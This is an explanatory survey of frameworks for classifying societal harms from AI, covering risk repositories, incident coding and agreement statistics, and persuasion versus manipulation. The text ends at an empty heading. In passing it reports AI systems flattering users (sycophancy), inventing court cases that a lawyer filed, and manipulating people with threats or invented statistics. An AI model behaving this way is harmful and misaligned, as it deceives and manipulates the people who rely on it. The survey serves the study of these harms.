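# Taxonomies and unifying frameworks for societal harms from AI systems

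## What societal harms from AI are and why researchers classify them

Societal harms from artificial intelligence are damage that AI systems do, or help people do, to things a population shares, such as public knowledge, courts, agencies and trust. Unlike an injury to a particular person, such as a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis, this damage may not be visible in any single case. Since the late 2010s, researchers have published dozens of schemes for classifying AI harms and fewer accounts of how one harm leads to another.

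AI can harm a public institution even when no single use of it is harmful. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agency that invites public comments on a proposed rule. The agency checks identities well enough to stop anyone posing as a crowd, and nearly everyone then starts writing with AI help. Each comment still comes from a real person, and none is fraudulent or harmful. But officials had been treating length, coherence and a well-built argument as rough signs of how much a writer knew and cared, and now every comment has these qualities. The staff therefore learn less from the comments, even though they have more to read.

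That is a thought experiment, but parts of it have happened. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand on government services, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI use. They include comments on Japan's energy plan, German environmental assessments and local development plans in the UK. Most involve ordinary users acting in good faith, and in 87% of them the driver was easily produced, legally sophisticated text. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The dataset cannot establish that AI caused the surges (a few began before ChatGPT came out in 2022), and Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate. Some channels have also not been flooded. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not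 Yet)* describes a filing to the US communications regulator in which people seem to have written the substance and used AI for the formulaic parts, much as lawyers have long used templates.

The Irish office that hears appeals over requests for environmental information has stopped accepting them by email, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). This case is messier than the imagined one because some of the AI-written material was wrong or irrelevant. Still, one official's concern was length alone, since with appeals that long "you are at risk of missing something or misinterpreting it". Another noted that some appellants are not "tech savvy" and would need exceptions. The office still takes appeals by post and through its website, but nobody can appeal by email, including people who have never used a chatbot.

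### Harm and risk, individual and societal

A harm is damage that has occurred to a person, a group, an institution or a shared resource. A risk is a harm that may occur, considered with its likelihood and severity. The lost email route is a small harm. An official in the same office was describing a risk when they wrote of lengthy AI-aided appeals that "I have no doubt they are coming".

Quantifying a risk means estimating both its likelihood and its severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimates both for 24 AI risks using a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 participants divided their probabilities among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more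 than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organizations and governments add no new safeguards.

Saeri and colleagues note that these percentages reflect experts' beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The scale is also weakest for societal harms. Its top level includes both a million deaths and the worldwide collapse of democracy, which the researchers acknowledge may not be equivalent. Harms such as a consultation that finishes on time but gives officials very little information are also hard to place on the scale.

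A harm does not become societal just by affecting many people. A fraud that robs a million pensioners is at first a million individual harms, and it becomes a societal harm as well if people stop believing phone calls from their bank. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count harassment, fraud, discrimination and privacy violations as individual-level harms, which companies and authorities usually deal with through content moderation, access controls or case-by-case enforcement. These tools don't help with the consultation, because there is no bad comment to remove and no request that a well-behaved model should refuse. A 2023 taxonomy by Critch and Russell has a separate category for such effects, in which many independently deployed systems together cause damage for which no single actor is primarily responsible.

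Calling this a harm is open to objection because the same tools let people take part who could never have written a persuasive letter to an agency. Schmitz and colleagues treat that easier access as a public good. A consultation with twice as many participants, each contributing half as much useful information, might be better or worse than the old one, depending on what the agency does next. Calling it a harm therefore requires judging the overall effect, not only the comments.

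### Taxonomies and unifying frameworks

A taxonomy is a set of defined categories with rules for placing cases in them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the largest, which sorts the risks named in existing schemes into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

The flooded consultation is hard to place in the taxonomy, and two careful people could well choose different subdomains. The subdomain for pollution of the information ecosystem covers personalized misinformation, but these comments are honest. The one for influence at scale requires an aim to manipulate, which nobody here has. "Governance failure" concerns governments that fail to regulate AI. Perhaps the nearest is the devaluation of human effort, whose definition mentions social systems that rely on such effort, although its examples are art, music, writing and coding.

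Even placing a harm in exactly the right category doesn't explain how it came about or what it leads to. A unifying framework explains how harms in different categories cause, strengthen or depend on one another. In the consultation, for example, many people might ask the same few chatbots for help, which makes their comments more alike. Officials facing thousands of similar comments might then turn to an AI summary, which omits the one unusual comment that contained local knowledge. Each step is a claim about cause and effect that evidence could refute. A category can be vague or useless, but it can't be false in the way a causal claim can, so taxonomies and unifying frameworks need different kinds of evidence.

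Some schemes fall between the two. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali argue in *ECHO* that preventing harms requires knowing where they come from, so sorting them is not enough. They therefore link five kinds of bias, which enter when people collect data or build, test and deploy a system, to the harms that might follow. To find these links, they gave people and a language model short hypothetical scenarios about medical diagnosis and hiring and asked which harms seemed plausible. The answers are evidence of what people expect, which is useful early in a project but weaker as a guide to what causes the harms. The scheme also links only causes to harms, leaving open whether one harm contributes to another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues come closer to a unifying framework by arranging seven failures around a loop in which institutions take in what the public tells them, process it and report back.

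### From fairness research to large catalogues

In the late 2010s, researchers studying algorithmic fairness drew one of the field's early distinctions, between allocational and representational harms. An allocational harm (often called "allocative") is a loss of access to opportunities, information or essential support, as when a hiring system screens out qualified women. A system causes representational harm when it reinforces a stereotype, demeans a group or leaves the group out, even if no one is denied a job or a loan. The distinction mattered because an audit of who got loans would miss representational harms.

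In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a classification of the risks of language models, the systems that generate text. Fairness researchers had mostly begun from decisions about people. Weidinger's group began from a technology and worked outward to what might go wrong with it. That choice gives a scheme focus at the price of reach, and Tantalaki and colleagues list a 2022 version of the work among several that cover a single technology, a single field such as healthcare, or a single audience such as policy analysts. For their own study they preferred a broader scheme that Shelby and colleagues published in 2023. It keeps the two older categories and adds three:

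- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some groups than for others;
- interpersonal harms, such as loss of privacy or of control;
- social system harms, meaning broad effects such as deeper institutional inequality or environmental damage.

Slattery and colleagues found that existing classifications often conflicted and that authors used the same terms, such as "privacy", for different things. They responded by combining the frameworks into one catalogue. The first version, in August 2024, held about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records the addition of 13 frameworks in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025, for a total of 74. Saeri and colleagues put the number of documented risks at 1,725.

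The database's 1,725 entries often describe the same danger under different names, which is why most of them fit into 24 subdomains. Some entries are based on recorded harms, and others on informed concern about what could happen. Among the December 2025 additions, a taxonomy by Li and colleagues draws on 499 publicly reported incidents, and a report from the research organization MITRE draws on 135 incidents involving chatbots. The same batch includes a government discussion paper and a research agenda, which partly cover harms that have not happened yet.

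### What a classification is for

The most obvious use of classifying harms is to find gaps in the literature. When the repository held 65 frameworks, Slattery and colleagues calculated that the average document mentioned eight of the 24 subdomains, and none mentioned all 24. Lack of capability or robustness appeared in 56% of documents, while pollution of the information ecosystem appeared in 16% and made up about 1% of the catalogued risks. These counts measure how much attention a risk has received, which is a poor guide to its severity. False or misleading information accounts for only 3% of the catalogued risks, yet the experts in the Delphi study ranked it among the five most severe.

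Categories also help people design tests, because a tester has to know what to measure. Toxic language is easy to test for because one can prompt a model, score the answer and repeat. Each comment in the flooded consultation would pass such a test. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose evaluations that treat a government channel as a system with limited resources under load. A tester working only from a list of bad outputs would not think to build this kind of test. In practice, the test could involve sending a mock agency more and more acceptable comments until its staff begin to miss things.

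Third, classification helps researchers compare incidents, which are recorded events in which an AI system is alleged to have caused or nearly caused harm. Slattery and colleagues count more than 3,000 in the public AI Incident Database. Similar headlines can cover different events. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that the UK health department classed 77% of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation as fraudulent bot submissions and left them out of its analysis. According to Planning Magazine, staff at the South Coast air quality agency in California grew suspicious of a batch of emails and contacted a small subset of roughly 175 senders. Five replied, three of them denied having written, and the agency never established whether AI had produced the text. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of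 staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a growing "wave" of comments and complaints that people had written with AI help to Newport City Council in Wales.

Classifying the three cases together as "AI floods public input" would obscure differences in what could remedy them. Checking identities would have stopped much of the first and might have settled the second, but it would not help Newport, where the problem is the volume and complexity of what people send. Newport also shows a limit of incident records, because a continuing increase has no single date to record.

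The last use of classification is assigning responsibility. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). All three fall on much the same people in an ordinary fraud, but on different groups in the consultation. The commenters jointly cause the load, though none of them does anything wrong. The agency can redesign its forms and has a duty to listen. The companies that built the chatbots made all of this easy. The Delphi panel, asked about AI risks in general, held the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it most responsible, and judged users and the general public most vulnerable.

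### Three mechanisms and four places

Three mechanisms recur across the schemes. The first is persuasion, in which an AI system changes what people believe or do. It sometimes does this by honest argument and sometimes by manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning.

Over-reliance means accepting or depending on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. It often grows out of cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an external tool. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a form of offloading in which people leave it to AI systems to form and uphold their beliefs.

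A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as input and changes later output. For example, people pick up phrases from a chatbot, and their writing is then used to train the next one. This can lead to homogenization, a narrowing of the range of ideas, styles or judgments in a population. All three mechanisms can create epistemic risk, a threat to people's individual or collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

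The mechanisms operate in four places, including system design and interfaces. System design covers the choices developers make in building and training a model. For example, training that rewards pleasing answers can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate. Interfaces are what users see and touch. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* connects attention-catching cues in interfaces to habits and cognitive offloading.

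Institutions are agencies, courts, schools and other bodies that receive submissions from people and make decisions. An information market consists of the producers, distributors and users of information, and the incentives that determine what people make, check and see. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say its main weakness is that plausible material has become easy to produce but is still slow to check. The four places overlap. For example, when a council answers residents through its own chatbot, the chatbot is an interface inside an institution, and a fault in it could be classified under either.

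## How taxonomies sort harms and how consistently people apply them

Taxonomy designers must choose what to sort by before they name any categories. A council chatbot that misleads residents could be grouped with other systems that cost people money, other accidents, other failures in public services, or other products whose makers ignored a warning. Published taxonomies differ mainly in which of these groupings comes first.

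### What schemes sort by

Shelby and colleagues sort by type of harm, using five types drawn from a review of 172 papers and other resources. Tantalaki and colleagues set out the subtypes of each. Quality-of-service harm, for example, includes the alienation people feel when a system works badly for them, the extra work they have to do and the services they miss. Interpersonal harm includes violence that technology makes easier, and representational harm includes denying people the chance to say for themselves who they are. A design team can use the list to think through whom it might hurt and how. The list is less useful for prevention because the same harm, such as losing a job, can result from either a skewed dataset or a careless manager.

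A causal scheme would separate the dataset from the manager. Slattery and colleagues built one with three parts for the MIT repository. "Entity" records whether a human's or an AI system's decision or action causes the risk. "Intent" records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and "timing" records whether the risk arises before or after the system is deployed. Each part has three values, including "other" for unclear cases, so there are 27 possible combinations.

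When the team applied this scheme to 1,612 risks from the literature, they classified 41% as caused by AI and 39% as caused by humans. They classified 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The coders recorded each risk as the source presented it, without adding their own interpretation. The percentages therefore describe how researchers write about AI risk and can't show whether people or AI systems cause more harm.

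The repository's other taxonomy sorts by domain, roughly as a library sorts by subject. Its seven domains are:

- discrimination and toxicity;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious actors and misuse;
- human-computer interaction;
- socioeconomic and environmental harms;
- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

A privacy specialist can find the relevant risks quickly in such a list. But the headings mix harms ("discrimination"), causes ("malicious actors") and settings ("human-computer interaction"). Fraud that uses a voice cloned from leaked recordings could fit under at least two of the headings. The 24 subdomains narrow the options but can still leave more than one.

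Critch and Russell sort risks by who is accountable, based on whose actions lead to a risk, whether those actors form a unified group, and whether they act deliberately. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, trace this taxonomy to fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backward from a bad outcome through the events that could have produced it. The taxonomy has six types. One is diffuse responsibility, as in the flooded consultation. Two others cover mistakes, where a system has a much bigger effect than its makers expected, or a worse one. A fourth covers makers who foresee damage but carry on for profit or influence, and the last two cover weapons used by criminals and by states.

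Two companies that did identical damage could thus be placed in different categories because only one of them foresaw it. This distinction helps assign blame, and courts make similar ones. But to apply it, a coder has to know what people inside a company expected, and outsiders seldom know that.

The most elaborate of these schemes classifies both the harmed party and the failure that led to the harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents for what harm occurred, who suffered it and how it arose. They distinguish seven kinds of affected party. Three interact with the system (individual users, organizations that use it, and its developers or deployers), and four do not (other individuals, other organizations, communities and society). They also define 14 "failure modes", grouped by the stage at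 which the failure occurs. Failures in use were the most common, appearing in 301 incidents, compared with 118 for development and evaluation, 112 for design and nine for release.

Joining the parts showed that most of the reported harm fell on people who had not used the system, which a list of harms alone could not have shown. The largest category, autonomy harm, appeared 178 times, and in all but one case it affected a person or organization other than the user. Li and colleagues argue that this weakens accountability, since the people who benefit from a tool bear little of its risk.

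An earlier analysis of 639 incident reports by Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite, that most harm fell on the person interacting directly with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because deepfakes usually target people who aren't interacting with the system. Different methods may also explain part of the difference. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify incidents involving a wider range of AI systems, while Li and colleagues coded theirs by hand.

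The hand coding also turned up a harm that had no category in the earlier taxonomies. Li and colleagues call it "overburdening ecosystems" and found 26 incidents in which AI-generated material polluted a space meant for human work or creativity. Their example is magazines that closed their online submission portals because editors could not cope with the volume. The flooded consultation, which fits none of the MIT subdomains well, would easily fit this category.

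Similar category names can cover different harms in different taxonomies. Nearly all of Li and colleagues' 178 autonomy harms are impersonation or loss of rights over one's work and likeness, and only one is a loss of autonomy in the everyday sense. In the MIT domain taxonomy, "loss of human agency and autonomy" refers to people handing key decisions to machines. A combined count of "autonomy harms" from the two would therefore be misleading.

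### How the MIT team built its taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues did not write their categories from scratch. They used best-fit framework synthesis, a method that begins with someone else's classification and changes it only where the evidence requires. In their case it went as follows:

1. The team searched academic databases and applied rules, fixed in advance, for which documents to include. They asked the authors of those documents for further suggestions and followed citations in both directions.
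2. They copied every risk they found into a database, with the quotation and page number.
3. From the classifications in those documents, they chose the one that best suited their purpose.
4. They sorted the risks into it. When a risk would not fit, they reworded a category, added one or rearranged the structure.
5. They repeated the sorting until the scheme could handle the material, and did so again when new documents came in.

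The method saves work and keeps the vocabulary familiar. It also lets the starting scheme shape the final one, since the team changes only what doesn't fit. A group that started from a different classification might have ended up with different domains that also fit every item.

During the sorting, the team found two kinds of classification in the literature that would not merge. Some were very general accounts of how risks arise, with categories such as "Diffusion of responsibility" and "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others listed more specific hazards, such as "Misuse" and "Noisy Training Data". Neither kind contains the other, because noisy data is only one of many ways an engineer can create a dangerous system by mistake, and data can be noisy through carelessness or sabotage. Combining both in a single tree would have meant repeating every hazard under every cause.

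The team therefore made two taxonomies and coded each risk under both. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces the causal taxonomy to Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, and the domain taxonomy to the language-model taxonomy by Weidinger's group. Database users can combine the two, for instance by filtering discrimination and toxicity risks by timing to separate systems that developers trained on toxic material from systems that show toxic material to users after release.

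### One court filing under four schemes

Incident 615 in the AI Incident Database concerns a lawyer in Colorado Springs who used ChatGPT for legal research. ChatGPT invented several cases, which the lawyer cited in a motion. The court denied the motion, and the lawyer then faced legal consequences. Li and Bickersteth used the incident to demonstrate their group's taxonomy in *Existing Risks of Generative AI* at PEPR 2025, a privacy engineering conference. The last row of the table gives their coding, and the other rows apply each scheme's definitions to the same facts.

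| Scheme | Where the filing goes | What the label captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby's types of harm | Allocative harm (a lost opportunity) | The client's loss in court | The invented cases, and the lawyer's failure to check them |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI or human; unintentional; after deployment | An accident with a product already in use | Everyone the accident hurt |
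| MIT domain taxonomy | False or misleading information, or overreliance and unsafe use | A likeness to errors in medicine, news and other fields | The court, and the client |
| Li and colleagues | Hallucination and improper use; reputational and civil-liberties harm; lawyer and client | Two failures that combined, and two people who suffered | The court's wasted time, and the effect of many such filings |

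The incident does not fit neatly into Shelby's scheme. The lawyer got very poor service, but quality-of-service harm covers only systems that work worse for some groups of people than for others. Allocative harm is closer if one assumes that the client lost something of value, but the incident description does not make clear whether the motion would have succeeded with real citations.

ChatGPT made up the cases and the lawyer filed them, but the "entity" part of the causal taxonomy doesn't let a coder select both "AI" and "human". Choosing "AI" suggests better models as the remedy, while choosing "human" suggests better professional habits. Coders can choose "other" when the cause is ambiguous, but that doesn't suggest any remedy. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing as many failure modes as apply. In court cases like this one, they judge that both failures were necessary for the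 harm, because accurate citations would have done no damage and a lawyer who looked up the false ones would have found that the cases didn't exist.

Two subdomains of the domain taxonomy fit the incident well. One covers systems that inadvertently generate false information, and the other covers people who trust a system too much or use it inappropriately in critical situations. An office that keeps one label per incident has to count it under either misinformation or human-computer interaction, so two offices with the same files could report different trends.

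Critch and Russell's scheme covers only harm on a societal scale, so it has no place for a single bad legal motion. If thousands of lawyers filed such motions and judges stopped accepting citations without checking them, that would be a clear case of diffuse responsibility, though each filing on its own would still fall outside the scheme.

When coding incidents, Li and colleagues deliberately did not speculate about harm that accumulates over months or years, and the databases they used rarely include it because they define an incident as a single event. This helps explain why, among 499 incidents, loss of trust in institutions appears only four times and over-reliance once. The low counts therefore don't show that over-reliance is rare.

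### Whether two people choose the same category

If classification depends this much on judgment, it matters how often people's judgments match. Suppose two people label 100 incidents and choose the same category for 80 of them. That sounds good, but some matches would occur even if both were guessing. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure that many of these studies use, corrects for luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

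Alpha is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. With five equally common categories, two people labeling at random would disagree on about 80% of incidents. Our two coders disagreed on 20%, so their alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 0.75. If there were only two categories and one received 90% of the labels, random labeling would produce disagreement 18% of the time, and the same 80% agreement would give an alpha of about −0.11. The coders would agree often only because nearly every incident goes in one category. By Krippendorff's convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support tentative ones.

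Abercrombie and colleagues relied on alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, to design their taxonomy for the AIAAIC Repository. The repository is a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The taxonomy has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. Between February and April 2024 its designers, volunteers from many professions, made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. Their software calculated alpha for each incident and diagrammed where the annotators disagreed, and the group revised the taxonomy in response. They expected the average alpha to rise toward 1 but never reach it.

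The paper explains this procedure but gives no alpha values, so readers cannot tell how far agreement rose. Even a steep rise would be hard to interpret, because it could come from clearer definitions or from annotators learning one another's habits at meetings they held at least every two weeks. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had yet tested the taxonomy.

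Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) do publish agreement scores in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They adapted Li and colleagues' approach to 1,331 incidents involving children, with two team members coding independently. On a random sample of 150, before any discussion, alpha was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes, so the coders agreed less about what had gone wrong than about what harm had resulted. They differed most over whether a use was improper or malicious, and whether a system had broken the norms of its setting or its operators had broken rules of governance.

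The study's main conclusion is that harm to children is associated with failures of deployment, governance and misuse more often than with defects in the model. This conclusion depends on the failure modes, whose scores are at the very bottom of the tentative range, and Jiao and colleagues call such findings provisional. Some of the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion. For example, if someone mistakes improper use for malicious use, the failure is still attributed to the user. A ranking of individual failure modes would be much less reliable.

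Even when coders agree on a label, it may also leave out what people need to know to prevent similar incidents. In one of the cases, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues assign each incident a single primary failure mode, in this case a general failure of robustness and reliability. Yet they call the model's error ordinary and blame the severity on the school's procedure, which didn't require a person to confirm the alarm before an armed response. They mention the missing step as a contributing failure, but their counts include only the primary one.

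Other teams have raised agreement by rewriting their categories. *HarmPot* (2024) studied how much offline harm social media posts might lead to, and its three annotators began with an agreement score of 0.25. The score rose to 0.53 after the researchers merged overlapping categories, added new ones and clarified the instructions. They made these changes together, so it is unclear which helped most. They then stopped pressing for agreement and decided to publish each annotator's labels separately, because they considered the task highly subjective.

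*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) describes a similar process for AI security incidents. Two of its authors coded 16 incidents and revised the questions. Three of them then coded five more, with agreement between 0.65 and 0.78. Five incidents are too few to support firm conclusions about consistency, and, as in Jiao and colleagues' study, the coders belonged to the team that developed the scheme. Officials or journalists new to the definitions would probably agree less often.

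### Lessons from the CSET framework

The AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a structure that users adapt to their own questions and data, rather than one fixed list. Users document their changes so that others can compare the results. The framework's central distinction is between tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, and intangible harm, which people usually cannot observe directly. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur.

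CSET designed its version for the AI Incident Database partly to reduce variation between annotators. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation but did not remove it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience. That matters most for intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a joke demeans anyone.

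When nobody knows whether a harm occurred, the same record could count as a harm in one dataset and as a possible harm in another. Li and colleagues coded such cases as if the worst had happened. When a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, for example, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered for it. Abercrombie and colleagues would have annotators mark such a harm as "potential". Jiao and colleagues used a worst-case flag, on which their two coders' agreement was only 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance.

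Societal harms are especially hard to define as incidents. Paeth and colleagues discuss Incident 348, in which YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the election. It isn't clear that any single viewer was harmed, so calling it an incident depends on a judgment about public debate as a whole. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud. Thousands of families suffered obvious harm, but it is hard to say when the incident began or ended, or whether each family's ordeal should count as a separate incident.

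CSET also used the database to work out how harm comes about. Mia Hoffmann's 2025 report for the center, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, derives six mechanisms from recorded incidents. Three involve intentional harm, in which people build a system to do harm, misuse one that others built for something else, or attack one. The other three are unintentional. The system fails, the people overseeing it fail, or the system works as intended but does harm because of where people use it, which Hoffmann calls "integration harm".

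Incident 615 combines a failure of the system with a failure of oversight. The flooded consultation looks more like integration harm, since every chatbot did what its user wanted. A category for systems that work properly is valuable because an investigator who looks only for malfunctions would find nothing wrong there. But the six mechanisms explain one incident at a time and don't cover how the harm in one makes the next more likely. A process too slow to produce a reportable event would also leave little trace in the records from which Hoffmann derived the mechanisms.

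### Classification by language model

Annotating by hand is slow. CSET covered nearly 300 incidents in two years and then discontinued the work. Sidhu and colleagues remark that none of the taxonomies in the AI Incident Database has been applied to all of it, but this is true only of human annotation. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a language-model tool that applied the MIT taxonomies and a severity scale adapted from CSET's to every incident.

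That tool feeds MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic on 13 kinds of harm. Ten come from CSET's taxonomy, and the team added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. According to MIT, the tool's labels match an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts' labels match each other. A tool can meet this standard, which is a reasonable one, and still often be wrong on questions that divide experts. And because one tool labels every incident, any bias it has affects the whole dataset, whereas the biases of several human coders may partly cancel out.

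Results for older models were worse. In 2024, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* reported agreement of only about 0.55 between a language model and human coders, and advised using such models only to support people. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of eight much newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.2, against human raters' consensus labels.

The test measured agreement in two ways. The first is the share of incidents for which two raters choose exactly the same category, with no correction for matches that occur by chance. The second, quadratic weighted kappa, suits scales with a natural order, such as severity, because its penalty grows with the square of the distance between two ratings. Confusing level 1 with level 4 therefore carries nine times the penalty of confusing level 2 with level 3. The measure doesn't suit domains such as misinformation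 and privacy, which have no natural order.

The tracker rates incidents one at a time and, according to its own notes, does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Better models won't remove this limit, which also makes the new category of epistemic harm narrower than its name suggests. The category can include a false story that misled people last March, but detecting a slow decline in people's ability to judge stories would require another kind of evidence.

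### Separate categories or informative ones

Coders would disagree less if categories never overlapped. In a July 2026 review of AI incident governance, Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories can be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every incident fits in exactly one, without becoming too coarse to be informative.

The MIT causal taxonomy is near the coarse end. Its "other" values ensure that everything fits somewhere, and coders should rarely have trouble with timing. But timing reveals very little about incidents. In an older view of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of them arose before deployment, so an analyst could guess "after" every time and almost always be right. A split of 98 to 2 gives about 0.14 bits of information per incident, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Intent divides the incidents far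 more evenly, with 51% tagged as intentional, but coders may disagree about it because it requires a judgment about what somebody expected to happen.

The AIAAIC taxonomy is one of the more detailed, and its designers accept some overlap between categories as a result. For example, they list "personal health deterioration" and "damage to public health" as separate harms, while noting that the first is likely to lead to the second if it affects enough people. Detailed taxonomies can also leave very few incidents in some categories. In Li and colleagues' dataset, about a dozen specific harms, including job loss and addiction, appear in just one incident each, which is too few to measure how consistently people apply the category or whether the harm is becoming more common.

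Designers have several ways to soften the trade-off, each with a drawback. A hierarchy lets coders agree on a broad type of harm while differing over the specific one, though the broad type may be too vague to act on. Allowing several labels removes false choices, such as the one between ChatGPT and the lawyer, but the totals then exceed the number of incidents, and a coder who habitually lists three harms will record more harm than one who lists only the most serious. *HarmPot* merged race, ethnicity and nationality into a single category, "Descent", which made the annotators' task easier. Anyone who later wants to separate hostility toward immigrants from hostility toward a racial minority will have to read the posts again.

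Using a causal scheme alongside a harm scheme avoids some of this, and Sidhu and colleagues see value in keeping several taxonomies for different purposes. But any combination needs updating. Technology categories drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now leave most incidents under "other". Revising the categories keeps them informative but breaks the comparison with earlier years. For example, "overburdening ecosystems" has no count in datasets that predate the category, even if editors and officials were already struggling with automated submissions. Language models could relabel old incidents with little effort whenever the categories change, but only using the details recorded at the time.

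## Persuasion and manipulation

To classify a case of persuasion, a coder has to know both how the influence worked and what it led to. A record that someone changed their mind after talking to a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated them, because a good argument can also change a mind.

### Harms of process and harms of outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides persuasion into two forms. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Both definitions describe a system's outputs, whether or not anyone intended the effect.

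Manipulation causes what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm, because it bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. Rational persuasion causes no process harm in this scheme, but it can still lead to outcome harm. In one of their examples, an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat a healthier diet, and the person develops an eating disorder. In another, it persuades someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and the person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Conversely, a chatbot that uses invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting causes process harm, even though the smoker is better off.

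Most company rules target outcomes, for instance by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. That works in clear cases but not for something like calorie counting, which helps some people and endangers others. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore concentrate on process and trace it back to the model. Their framework links features of a model to six mechanisms of persuasion:

- trust and rapport;
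- anthropomorphism, or seeming human;
- personalization;
- deception and lack of transparency;
- manipulative strategies, such as threats and scapegoating;
- changes to how a choice is presented.

For example, a model that adapts to users' psychological traits (the feature) can aim frightening messages at an anxious person (the mechanism), who then makes a rushed purchase (the harm). The same feature could also help the model give that person the reasons most relevant to them, so El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalization itself. They based the links on a literature review and workshops with academics.

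The two forms of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session. Selective use of true facts is even harder to classify. David Rand, a senior author on two of the main experiments on AI persuasion, told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a way of changing how a choice is presented, but every advocate cherry-picks to some extent.

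### Searching for persuasion in the MIT taxonomy

The MIT domain taxonomy spreads persuasion over at least three subdomains instead of giving it its own. In the domain for malicious actors, subdomain 4.1 covers disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and 4.3 covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In the domain for AI system safety, subdomain 7.2 covers dangerous capabilities and lists persuasion alongside weapons development and cyberattacks. A chatbot that persuades a pensioner to hand over their savings would go under 4.3, and one that spreads propaganda for a government would go under 4.1. A laboratory result showing that a model could do either would go under 7.2.

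Of these three definitions, only 7.2 uses the word "persuasion", and the other two refer to manipulation. Searching them for "persuasion" would find a capability of advanced models but miss propaganda and fraud. Collecting everything in all three subdomains would include too much, because they also cover risks from surveillance, cheating and weapons. A reliable count would require searching the whole database for several related words and then reading the entries.

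Even then, some cases would have no obvious place, such as the healthy-eating advice or a chatbot that flatters its users without being told to. Neither involves a malicious actor or a capability for mass harm.

### What moves people in a conversation

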